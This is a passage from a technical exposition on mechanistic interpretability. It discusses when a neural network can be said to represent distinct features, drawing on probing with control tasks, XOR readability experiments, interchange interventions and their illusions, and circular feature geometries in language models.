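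In other ways the standard is too strict. Several layers together could carry out a decoding procedure that a single layer can't. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement an iterative form of sparse optimisation, so a language model could in principle store features too densely for a linear map to recover, then decode them in later layers. The proof doesn't show that trained models do this. Shi and colleagues add that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value to the researcher's tolerance. For example, a neuron that only has to favor "dog" over "teapot" can work with a poor estimate.

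These objections to the next-layer standard weaken a verdict that two features have merged more than a verdict that they are separate. If one weighted sum of the layer's activations recovers a feature accurately, the layer has made the distinction available, and the rest of the network needs little further computation to extract it. If no weighted sum does, the distinction may still be there in a form that takes several steps to extract.

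### When the probe does the work

Even after fixing the class of probes, a researcher has to train one, and it may learn the task itself instead of finding an answer already present in the layer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) notes that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The injectivity theorem later showed that transformer representations lose no information about the input.

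Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a *control task*, in which the answers are random but learnable. Suppose a probe has to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might always be a preposition and "run" always an adjective. The language model can't have learned these labels in training, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

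They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have achieved much of its score by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, randomly switches off parts of it during training, but this didn't reliably raise selectivity.

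Control accuracy also depends on the representation, though. To look up the random label for "dog", the probe must first identify the word from the activation, and some layers make that easier than others. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, selectivity was higher on ELMo's second layer than on its first, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the researchers used the same kinds of probe but replaced the trained model with a random one. It is therefore safer to say that high selectivity makes one alternative explanation less likely, namely that the probe memorised a label for each word. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes further and treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

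Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed another answer in 2020, a measure called *usable information*. It is based on the surprise of a prediction, which is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer. For a chosen class of decoders, usable information is the lowest average surprise they can reach without the activation, minus the lowest they can reach with it. If the class contains every function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

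In a small example of the difference code, a quarter of the photographs contain only a dog head, a quarter only a car front and half neither, so h is 1, −1 or 0. We want to predict "dog head or car front", which is true half the time. Without the activation, the best prediction is a probability of ½, with a surprise of 1 bit. A probe that converts a weighted sum of h into a probability can't improve on that, because h = 1 and h = −1 have the same correct answer but lie on opposite sides of 0. The usable information for such probes is therefore 0 bits. With the same photographs and activation, a probe that can first compute ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) and then add them is right every time, so the usable information is 1 bit.

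Usable information can increase as a network processes its input, because early layers may rearrange the input into a form that a linear map can read. No layer can contain more mutual information about a dog than the photograph does, so mutual information can't measure what the network achieves by recognising one. Garg and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Alain and Bengio that linear classifiers extract features such as cats and dogs more successfully from the deeper layers of vision models. Measuring usable information still requires someone to choose the class of decoders, and the measure provides no reason to prefer one.

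Researchers also compare a trained network with an untrained one of the same design. If a probe does equally well on both, its success is no evidence that the network learned anything. An untrained language model still gives different words different activations, so a probe with plenty of data can learn each word's most common part of speech from them. Hewitt and Liang credit Zhang and Bowman (2018) with showing that limiting the probe's training data helps to tell trained representations from random ones. This is presumably because memorising thousands of words takes more examples than learning a distinction already present in the activations.

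Borobia and colleagues recently applied the same comparison to sparse autoencoders, training them identically on a language model and on a randomly initialised copy, in ten pairs of layers. On the random copy, interference stayed within 0.65% of the theoretical minimum, close to that of random directions. It exceeded the minimum by more on the trained model, and the fitting procedure alone is unlikely to explain this. The difference shows that training changed the geometry, but not that any particular latent matches a feature.

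*Refit the Probe* (2026) describes probes on small networks trained on problems such as parity (whether a count is odd or even) and nested brackets. As a control, the researchers gave each sequence the labels of another sequence. The real probes were almost always right on these two problems, while the control probes did no better than guessing from position. Label frequencies therefore can't explain the real probes' accuracy, but shuffled labels follow no rule, so the control wouldn't detect a probe that worked out parity for itself. The researchers also repeated one analysis with a nonlinear probe. It scored slightly higher than the linear one on some networks (0.969 against 0.961 in one layer) and recovered nothing extra on others, so using only linear probes made little difference to that result.

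A fitted probe can also perform worse than the best probe in its class. Borobia and colleagues trained small networks whose readout was a linear map followed by a threshold, then fitted probes from a class that included that readout. In all the wider networks trained with a fourth-power loss, the fitting procedure did not find the network's readout, even though that readout would have scored better than the chosen probe on the objective used for selection.

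## Does a readable feature count if the network does not use it?

A feature can be easy to read from a layer even if no later part of the network uses it. The best-known evidence concerns a XOR b ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of the two features a and b is present.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that when a language model makes features a and b linearly readable, it may also make a XOR b linearly readable, even with no obvious use for it. He claimed this only for one setting but guessed that it was common. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), Sam Marks ran experiments to refute a general version of the claim, which he thought was absurd, but it held in every case he checked.

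### Why AND and OR come free

Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, a probe can read both, and all four combinations are equally common. A probe that adds a and b can detect "a or b" with a threshold of ½ and "a and b" with a threshold of 1½, without the network having to compute anything extra for either.

A linear probe cannot, however, detect XOR from a weighted sum αa + βb. The sum would have to exceed some threshold t when only a is present and when only b is present, so α and β must both be greater than t. It must not exceed t when neither is present, so t can't be negative. But then α + β is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the probe also fires when both are present. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, for example by detecting OR, which gives an accuracy of 75%.

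"Free" here refers to accuracy, which measures only how often the sum falls on the correct side of a threshold. By the stricter R² measure, the best weighted sum of a and b scores ⅔ for AND and 0 for XOR. The argument also assumes all-or-nothing features. If a and b vary in strength and count as present above some cut-off, even AND may not be linearly readable.

A linear probe can read XOR if the activation contains something further. A separate direction for AND would be enough, because

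a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b).

An accurate linear probe for XOR is therefore evidence that the network has combined a and b in a nonlinear step, but it doesn't show why.

### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

Marks used statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", together with their negations, about 1,500 of each. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He ran the language model LLaMA-2-13B on them, took the layer 14 activation at the final full stop, and trained linear probes on 80% of the data. The features were whether the text begins with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and whether the statement is true. He chose the first two because their XOR has no natural meaning that might be useful for the model to track.

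On the remaining 20%, his probes for the XORs had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. When he subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each negated statement, and did the same for the non-negated statements with their own average, a linear probe could no longer read "not" but could still read the XOR of "Alice" and "not". He got similar results with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed".

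As a control, Marks shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what it has learned but keeps many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", since different words still have different embeddings. But the XOR probe did not exceed the 75% accuracy that computing OR would give, so the result depends on training.

Whether the XOR of two readable features is also readable may also depend on the model or the features. One reader tried the experiment on another model, using 100,000 Amazon reviews and the features "Alice" and positive sentiment. Probes exceeded 90% on each feature but reached at most 75% on the XOR. The reader had low confidence in this result, but it is a reason not to assume that every pair of readable features has a readable XOR.

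### How many XORs could there be?

The claim can't be true of every pair of readable features. If every pair had a readable XOR, we could combine that XOR with a third feature, then a fourth, and so on. N features would produce 2ᴺ − 1 readable combinations, counting the features themselves. Marks thought most people would be shocked to learn that models represent exponentially more features than previously supposed.

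Each activation in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 entries. If the original features are independent and each is present half the time, all of their combinations are uncorrelated with one another, so recovering every combination exactly with weighted sums takes one dimension per combination. Thirteen features give 8,191 combinations, which is more than 5,120. Fewer dimensions can be enough if a probe's output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, but a theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that N features still require at least 2 to the power N/2 dimensions, which exceeds 5,120 at 25 features.

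The network therefore can't represent every XOR, and XORs of pairs take up much less capacity than XORs of larger combinations. Shah expected XORs of three or more features to be represented more weakly if they arise by accident, and to be less worth learning if the model computes them because they are useful. Marks objected that usefulness can't be the whole explanation, because the XORs of pairs in his experiments already looked useless.

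Marks had another reason to be surprised, because a probe for truth trained on statements that begin with "Alice:" also worked well on statements that begin with "Bob:". In the Alice statements, the truth feature always matches the XOR of truth and "begins with Bob", so the training data doesn't distinguish them. If both directions vary equally, the probe will give them equal weight. In the Bob statements, the XOR takes the opposite value from truth, so the two contributions would cancel and the probe would do no better than chance.

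The likely reason is that the XORs vary less than the original features. Suppose the two values of the XOR lie half as far apart as those of the truth feature, and the probe weights each direction by that distance. The score for a true statement is then proportional to 1 + ¼ on the Alice statements and 1 − ¼ on the Bob statements, so the probe still classifies the Bob statements correctly, but by a smaller margin. This fits what Marks found when he ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them. "Not" appeared on the first direction and "Alice" on the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

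### Useful computation or by-product

The XORs may exist because they are useful. With a, b and a XOR b all readable, a linear probe can detect any true-or-false combination of a and b, so more combinations are available to later layers. XOR with "not" is also sensible to compute, since it turns the truth of a plain statement into the truth of its negation. It is harder to explain why a model would compute "true XOR banana". One suggestion in the discussion that followed was that early layers compute many combinations in advance because the ones the text will require can't be predicted. If so, pruning or compressing a model should make the useless XORs fade, and removing them should make the model worse at picking up new tasks from its prompt. Neither Marks nor the commenters reported testing these predictions.

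On the rival account, XORs are a by-product. A transformer's attention heads compete for limited attention, so a head that helps compute both a and b may contribute a little less to a when b is present. The activation's representation of a then varies slightly with b, and a probe can use that difference. Marks found most plausible the related idea that a probe combines many useful features, each slightly correlated with "a and b". He was still puzzled that such a rough method would give nearly perfect accuracy.

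Fabien Roger, replying to Marks, tested the by-product account by passing artificial inputs through ten random ReLU layers. XOR was readable when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not when it contained only one. Real transformers often store features redundantly, though perhaps not to that degree.

A later toy network shows how by-products can arise from useful computation. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the AND of every pair among 100 on-off inputs, with exactly three on at a time. There are 4,950 such pairs, but a typical network had only 1,000 neurons. After training, every neuron contributed to every answer, rather than each pair having its own group of neurons. The weights from the inputs took only two values, one positive and one negative.

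For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes, depending on whether they give a positive or negative weight to each input. Call the average outputs of these classes A (positive to both), B₁ and B₂ (positive to one), and C (negative to both). With the representative values that Newgas gives, and ignoring the other inputs,

a AND b = 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂).

The same four averages also provide every other true-or-false function of the pair, although the training task asked only for AND. Solving for XOR gives

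a XOR b = (20/3)(B₁ + B₂ − 2C).

The largest weight is now about 13 instead of 4, so the readout amplifies interference from the other inputs more. This suggests that useful computation and by-products aren't really alternatives, because a network that needs to compute many ANDs can make XORs readable without extra computation, even if it never uses them. However, computing every AND was useful for Newgas's network, and it is unclear whether computing "Alice and not" is useful for a language model.

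None of these experiments shows whether the models use the XORs, because the researchers only read the activations. Marks said he would normally reserve "linearly represents" for features that the model uses.

### Erasing a feature and swapping its value

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens. A small example makes the procedure easier to follow. Let d be 1 if a photograph contains a dog head, let c be 1 if it contains a car front, and let x be d XOR c. Suppose a layer stores

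h = (d + c, d − c, x)

and the next layer computes a dog score of h₁ + h₂ and a car score of h₁ − h₂. A score of 2 produces the corresponding label, and a score of 0 doesn't. The network ignores h₃. If the four kinds of photograph are equally common, a linear probe recovers d, c and x perfectly, so the recovery criterion gives all three the same standing.

*Amnesic probing*, a method that Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, works by erasing a feature:

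1. Train a linear probe for the feature.
2. Remove from every activation the part that lies along the probe's weights.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until new probes do no better than guessing.
4. Run the rest of the network on the edited activations and measure how much its behaviour suffers.
5. Remove the same number of random directions as a control, because a large enough edit may harm any network.

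An *interchange intervention* swaps a feature's value instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, replaces the feature's value in the base activation with the value from the source, and runs the rest of the network. The table shows the results of both methods on a photograph that contains only a dog.

| Edit | Activation | Dog score | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|
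| None | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Erase d | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Erase x | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Take c from a photograph of a car | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Erasing the dog head removes the dog label, while erasing the XOR changes nothing. Swapping in the car's value for c produces both labels, so the network responds to the two features separately.

Interchange interventions can also distinguish between algorithms that give the same outputs. Suppose one hypothesis is that the network assigns the dog label when d is 1, and another is that it does so when c XOR x is 1, where x is d XOR c. The two rules agree on every photograph, because c XOR (d XOR c) equals d. Probes can't distinguish them, because they recover d, c and x equally well.

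To test the rule based on d, we swap d between photographs. Four kinds of base and four kinds of source give 16 pairs, and the dog label follows the rule in all of them. The proportion of pairs in which the label follows the rule is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*, here 100%. To test the other rule, we swap x, which the layer stores in h₃. Under this rule, the dog label should change whenever the two photographs have different values of x, but it never changes. The label therefore follows the rule only in the 8 pairs with equal values of x, and the accuracy is 50%.

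The same example shows that a network may be able to recover a feature after we erase it. Erasing d leaves the activation (c, −c, x). No weighted sum of these numbers correlates with d, so a typical linear probe finds nothing. Yet the photograph contains a dog exactly when c and x differ, so a later layer with a nonlinear step could still compute d. If erasing a feature has no effect, the network may not use that feature, or it may have rebuilt the feature from the rest of the activation.

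Erasing a property and probing for it can give very different results. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property didn't predict how much a language model's performance dropped when they erased that property.

### Edits that take an unusual route

A successful swap can also mislead. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that editing a chosen direction in the activation can produce the expected output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

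Suppose a network computes three numbers, (u, v, w), from each photograph and outputs w + 2v. Both u and w equal d, but the network doesn't use u. Because v is 0 for every photograph, the output depends entirely on w.

Now a researcher swaps only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal between u and v. Replacing this part in a photograph without a dog with the part from a dog photograph changes (0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, 0), and the output rises from 0 to 1. The reverse swap changes (1, 0, 1) to (½, −½, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. The interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%, even though the researcher never changed w. The swap changed v based on the information in u. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like u *disconnected*, because it has no effect on the output, and a direction like v *dormant*, because it affects the output but normally carries no information.

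Simple checks expose the trick in this example. The edit gives v values of ½ and −½, which never occur on real photographs. Swapping u alone has no effect, and neither does swapping v alone, since v is 0 in both photographs. In a real layer with thousands of entries, a search for directions that maximise interchange accuracy may well find such mixtures.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, showing that some intuitive and desirable explanations also satisfy it. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. Their reply is a reason to be careful about calling an intervention illusory, but the pathway still matters. An edit that forces a network to treat dogs and cars differently shows that the network can do so, but a claim about the network's own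 concepts has to describe what it does on ordinary inputs.

### When the map does the work

In the dog-and-car example, we swapped d by converting the activation to the coordinates d and c, changing d, and converting back. Researchers call this conversion an *alignment map*. Under the general framework, *causal abstraction*, an algorithm describes a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables match interventions on the network. The alignment map doesn't have to be linear, although ours was.

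Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without such a restriction, any network can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One of these is that different inputs produce different activations, the property that makes an unrestricted decoder uninformative. Another is that the layer's activations can produce every possible output. Their framework also requires the algorithm and the network to give the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

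The rule based on c XOR x shows how this can happen. It scored 50% when we swapped h₃. We could instead choose a nonlinear map that reads d and c from the first two entries and converts each pair (d, c) to (c, d XOR c). The map is reversible because no two pairs become the same. If we swap the new second coordinate and convert back, d takes whatever value the rule predicts, and the dog score changes with it. Accuracy rises to 100%, but only because the map now computes the XOR, while the network still ignores x.

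Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in practice. Their main test on language models used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model has to complete with "Mary". With a powerful nonlinear map, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. In a separate experiment, they used small networks that judge whether pairs of objects match. Earlier work had found the algorithm easier to locate in the first layer of such networks than in later ones, but this difference disappeared when Sutter and colleagues allowed more complex maps.

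Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, as Sutter and colleagues agree. But this restriction assumes that networks store features linearly, so it would miss features stored in something like the difference code.

Another reply is to treat the complexity of the map as part of the result. In the Pythia experiments, the map needed for a perfect alignment became simpler during training. This suggests that training puts the relevant features into a form that the map no longer has to construct. Comparing trained networks with random ones can measure this change, much as control tasks do for probes. Sutter and colleagues object that nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Choosing the map in advance and testing it on kinds of edit that played no part in the choice would leave less freedom to fit an algorithm afterwards, but researchers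 would still have to judge which maps are reasonable.

### Six levels of claim

These experiments support claims of quite different strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels, and the table shows where the evidence from XORs and interventions falls among them.

| Level | What the claim requires | Where the evidence stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder does better than a prediction that ignores the activation | An XOR probe with 75% accuracy is enough |
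| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | Marks's nearly perfect probes, with accuracy in place of R² |
| 3. Identification | A method recovers the feature directions themselves from activations | Probes don't show this, since reading weights can differ from feature directions |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation | Erasing or swapping one feature doesn't test this |
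| 5. Causal deployment | An intervention on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Erasure with controls, or interchange with checks on the pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the effects of changes, inside the network and in its outputs, that it was not fitted to | Interchange counts only if the tests go beyond those used to find the map |

The first level, statistical encoding, is very easy to reach. If a and b are readable and balanced, a detector for "a or b" predicts their XOR better than chance, so the XOR can count as statistically encoded even if the network does not compute it.

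Meeting a higher level doesn't always mean meeting the lower ones. Shi and colleagues present the levels as different commitments, and a later layer that works with a poor estimate of a feature could meet the fifth level without meeting the second. The fifth level also requires the effect to go "through the claimed pathway". The swap along the diagonal of u and v changes the output as predicted, but it fails this requirement because the network normally uses w. At the sixth level, a perfect alignment with a random network can't explain how the network does the task, because the network can't do it.

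### What each side of the 2022 dispute has to show

The two-concept side argued from a network that rebuilds two features from one number, h. In that example, the decoder is the rest of the network, so a distinction that meets the second level also meets the fifth. Changing h from 1 to −1 in the difference code changes the output from a dog head to a car front. InceptionV1 is not arranged this way. A probe that separates dog heads from car fronts in one of InceptionV1's layers would support "the network can tell them apart" only in the sense of the second level. The stronger claim, that they are distinct in the network's ontology, needs at least the fifth level, and showing that a whole series of layers is organised around the distinction would need the sixth.

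The one-concept side could defend its negative claim in two ways. It could show that even a decoder as powerful as the remaining layers can't recover the difference between dog heads and car fronts from the activation. Later layers then couldn't respond to the difference unless they got the information by another route. This would be decisive, but it is hard to show for a wide layer. Alternatively, the one-concept side could accept that the difference is readable but deny that the network uses it. The XOR experiments make this defence more plausible than it may have seemed in 2022, because they suggest that training can leave readable distinctions that serve no apparent purpose.

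To support that defence, a researcher would have to swap the dog-head and car-front values across many photographs and find no effect on any output that matters. The later proposal, that the network has a single concept of "dog head or car front", also needs evidence that changing the combined value changes what the network does. For a classifier with separate dog and car categories, the swap could easily count against the one-concept view. If putting a dog's value into a photograph of a car raises the dog scores and lowers the car scores through the network's usual pathway, dog heads and car fronts are not "the same thing" to that network.

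## When are two features two, and not one feature with parts?

Swapping a dog-head value into a photograph of a car assumes that "dog head" is a sensible unit to swap. The researcher chose the values d and c in advance, and the network may divide up the same activation differently. The position of a clock hand takes two numbers, one horizontal and one vertical, but few people would call these two concepts. We therefore need a reason to count dog heads and car fronts as two.

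### Independent parts and exclusive parts

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a statistical criterion. They let a feature's value consist of several numbers, and ask whether rotating and shifting the axes can split those numbers into two groups, a and b, in one of two ways:

- a and b are statistically independent, so neither gives any information about the other.
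- a and b are never active at the same time.

A feature is *reducible*, and counts as two smaller features, if either split exists. Otherwise it is *irreducible*. The latitude and longitude of a place might split in the first way. The breed of a dog, written as a list with one entry per breed, splits in the second way, because only one entry is nonzero at a time. The position of the clock hand doesn't split in either way. Its horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one down to two values, both coordinates are usually nonzero, and rotating the axes doesn't help because a circle looks the same from every angle.

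For dog heads and car fronts, the value is the pair (d, c). In the 2022 example the two never occur together, so every photograph that contains one of them lies at (d, 0) or (0, c). The pair therefore splits in the second way, and dog heads and car fronts are two features under this definition. The one-concept side had used the same fact, that they never occur together, to argue that training leaves them merged.

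However, we reached this verdict by applying the definition to the pair (d, c), without looking at the network. If we apply it instead to the single number that a narrow layer stores, even the difference code counts as one feature, because a single number can't be split. Yet a ReLU can recover both d and c from that number. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and doesn't involve interventions.

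Real data rarely fit the definition exactly, so they also use two softer scores. The separability index is the least information that one part gives about the other across all rotations. The mixture index, for a feature with two numbers, is the largest share of active inputs that falls in a narrow band around some straight line. If dog heads and car fronts are equally common, their mixture index is at least 0.5, because all the dog photographs lie on one axis. Seven equally common points spaced evenly around a circle score 2/7, or about 0.29, because a line passes through at most two of them.

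### Circles of days and months

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. An SAE tends to cover a circle with many entries that point in similar directions, so the researchers grouped entries by the angles between them, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along the directions in which they varied most.

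In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, had circles for days and months. The day group in GPT-2 had a mixture index of 0.475, which is closer to the value for our idealised dogs and cars than to the value for seven evenly spaced points. The case for irreducibility therefore depends mostly on how these groups compare with others. Out of 1,000 groups, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th on a score that combined both indices.

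To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They trained a linear probe to map the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They then moved that point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that Mistral uses the point's angle to determine the day.

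In layer 8 of Mistral, editing the plane the SAE found worked nearly as well as editing the plane the probe found. After the edit, the new answer scored higher than the old one by an average of 2.01 with the SAE's plane and 2.58 with the probe's. When the researchers reused both planes in layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave a difference of 2.32, while the probe's plane had almost no effect. This makes it less likely that the circle appears only because the probe was fitted to a circle.

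The averaging step limits what these edits show. Engels and colleagues included it because the activation may contain backup information about the day outside the circle. But the experiment shows only that the circle is sufficient once that other information is removed, and the intact model may not rely on it. GPT-2 also has clean circles, but it answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, and the researchers did not intervene on its circles. They also don't know why they found so few interpretable features of this kind.

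*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a different test, which fine-tuned a language model to bring its activations closer to an ideal circular arrangement. The model then reached 73.3% accuracy on a months task with sums of up to 96. Training towards evenly spaced points on a line, using probes fitted to ordinary addition problems, gave 29.0%, no improvement on the original model. Training towards a line with probes fitted to the months task did not beat the circle either. This suggests that later layers can make good use of a circle, but not that the model was already using one.

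### Twelve months squeezed into a plane

A circle can also appear when a network doesn't use position on it. Prieto and colleagues found one in networks that compress lists of the words in a passage. "January" appears in the same passages as "February" and "December" more often than with "August", so the correlations among the months form a ring. The networks' directions for the twelve months also form a circle, although the networks only had to record which words were present. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. On this account, the months are twelve one-dimensional features, and the circle is an efficient way to pack them.

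We can't use the definition of irreducibility to choose between the two accounts, because compression changes the result. Suppose we write the day of the week as seven numbers, with a 1 for the current day and 0 for the others. The number for Monday is 0 on six days out of seven, so the mixture index is at least 6/7, which is strong evidence of separate features. If a network compresses the same seven days into a plane as the corners of a heptagon, the index falls to 2/7. The days now look like a single irreducible feature, although the network may still need only the identity of the day.

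Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether correlations in the data explain the arrangement. They call a feature *presence-coding* if a linear classifier can detect whether a property is present, and *value-coding* if a linear map can recover a quantity such as a coordinate. In one experiment, they trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so there were no correlations to produce a map. Even so, a probe trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The network computes with these coordinates, since keeping only the directions that encode them reduced its accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions reduced it to 22%.

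The evidence on days and months in language models is mixed. Mistral's answers depend on the angle, which suggests a value that varies around the circle. The phrase "very early on Monday" also falls slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Compression is a more natural explanation for the circles in GPT-2, since they don't enable it to do arithmetic with days and months.

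Compression can also merge features. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues could represent two features that always occurred together as a single sum. The word networks of Prieto and colleagues show partial merging. These networks reconstructed "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members with an R² above 0.5 in ordinary passages, but close to 0 when the word appeared alone, because they inferred each name largely from the words around it. Even words with an R² below 0.3 tended to lie near related words, such as medical terms near other medical terms. A network can therefore place a word in the right subject area before it can distinguish that word from related ones.

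Shi and colleagues point out that when a network merges correlated features, a method that reports one merged feature may be describing the network correctly, even if the data contain two. But the method can also cause the mixing. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs that were allowed too few active entries mixed correlated features even when the features' directions were at right angles.

### A curve for counting characters

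The clearest example of a network using a curved representation as a whole is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives text as tokens rather than individual characters.

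The average activations for counts of 1 to 150 characters so far follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. A linear probe still recovers the count with an R² of 0.985, so a good linear fit doesn't establish that the count has a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues argue that keeping the counts distinguishable takes more than one dimension, but that a separate dimension for each count would be wasteful. A method related to SAEs found ten dictionary entries along the curve, including one active for counts of about 35 to 55 and another for 45 to 65.

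These ten entries meet neither condition for being separate features. Neighbouring entries are often active together, so they aren't exclusive, and each gives information about the other, so they aren't independent. The model also appears to use the curve as a whole. Some attention heads rotate it against a similar curve for the line width, so that the two match when a certain number of characters remain. When the researchers replaced one count's average activation with another's, within the six dimensions alone, the model's prediction about the line break changed. Removing these dimensions had a large effect only on predictions of line breaks.

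Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten entries and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same representation. The curve makes the calculation easier to follow, but a researcher must already know which quantity to look for.

### Changing one thing at a time

Irreducibility depends on which combinations occur in the data, but we could instead ask which combinations are possible. In 2024, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch defined two concepts as *causally separable* if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The change from English to French and the change from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both. Park and colleagues also proposed a way to measure angles under which separable concepts should be at right angles, and found that they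 approximately were in LLaMA-2.

Dog heads and car fronts are causally separable, because someone can photograph a dog in front of a car even if the training data contains no such picture. The labels "noun" and "verb" are not causally separable when applied to the same word in a sentence, but the definition by Engels and colleagues would still count them as two features because they never occur together. Using causal separability as the test for distinct concepts will therefore sometimes give a different answer from that definition.

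Causal separability describes the concepts themselves, so a further test is needed to show whether a network can vary them separately. RAVEL, a benchmark that Jing Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests this with facts about cities and other entities. A researcher might run a model on a question about Paris and replace only the part of the activation that supposedly holds the country with the corresponding part for Tokyo. When asked for the country, the model should now answer Japan, but when asked for the continent or the language, it should still answer Europe or French. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. In the original comparison, a method trained to do both at once scored best, and SAEs did less well.

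More recent results make high scores harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison in which SAEs with parts kept at or near their random starting values scored 0.73 in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. In a later layer and in another model, both kinds scored around 0.5, so the test could barely distinguish them. A 2026 audit recommended RAVEL because its scores were repeatable and differed between some SAE designs, but did not check those scores against known features. A high score shows that a method gives good control over an attribute, but the direction it edits may not be the network's own.

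Low scores can be ambiguous too. A city's country largely determines its continent. If a network stores the country and looks up the continent from it, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia. The network would then fail RAVEL's test even if it has distinct concepts of country and continent.

The difference code also fails a test of separate editing, because no value of h can represent both a dog head and a car front. The one-concept side expected features in more general systems to combine freely, but dog heads and car fronts can't do so here, even though they are distinct features.

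### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

All these tests assume that a layer has one correct list of features. A thought experiment from an online discussion among interpretability researchers challenges this assumption. Suppose a language model has a thousand animal features, such as elephant, giraffe and parrot, and only a few are active at once. It stores them in a fifty-dimensional space spanned by directions for fifty attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length. Each animal's direction is a combination of these attribute directions.

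Some circuits (parts of the network that carry out a particular calculation) use the animal features, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Other circuits use the attributes. One might connect furry animals with allergies, while another might use the size direction for houses and economies as well. Since the model uses both the animal features and the attributes in its computation, both belong to its ontology.

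A smaller example shows why one dictionary can't describe both. Let the size direction be (1, 0), the furriness direction (0, 1) and the bear direction (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the activation is (3, 4). A circuit that reads size gets 3, and one that reads furriness gets 4. A circuit that reads the bear direction gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. We can rebuild the activation in either of two ways:

3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4)

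5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

If the dictionary contains all three directions with the values 3, 4 and 5, their sum is (6, 8), twice the activation. The same happens in the full example, where the animal features alone add up to the activation, and so do the attributes. Including both gives twice the activation. A more powerful encoder can't fix this, because the features don't add up to the activation at the values we want.

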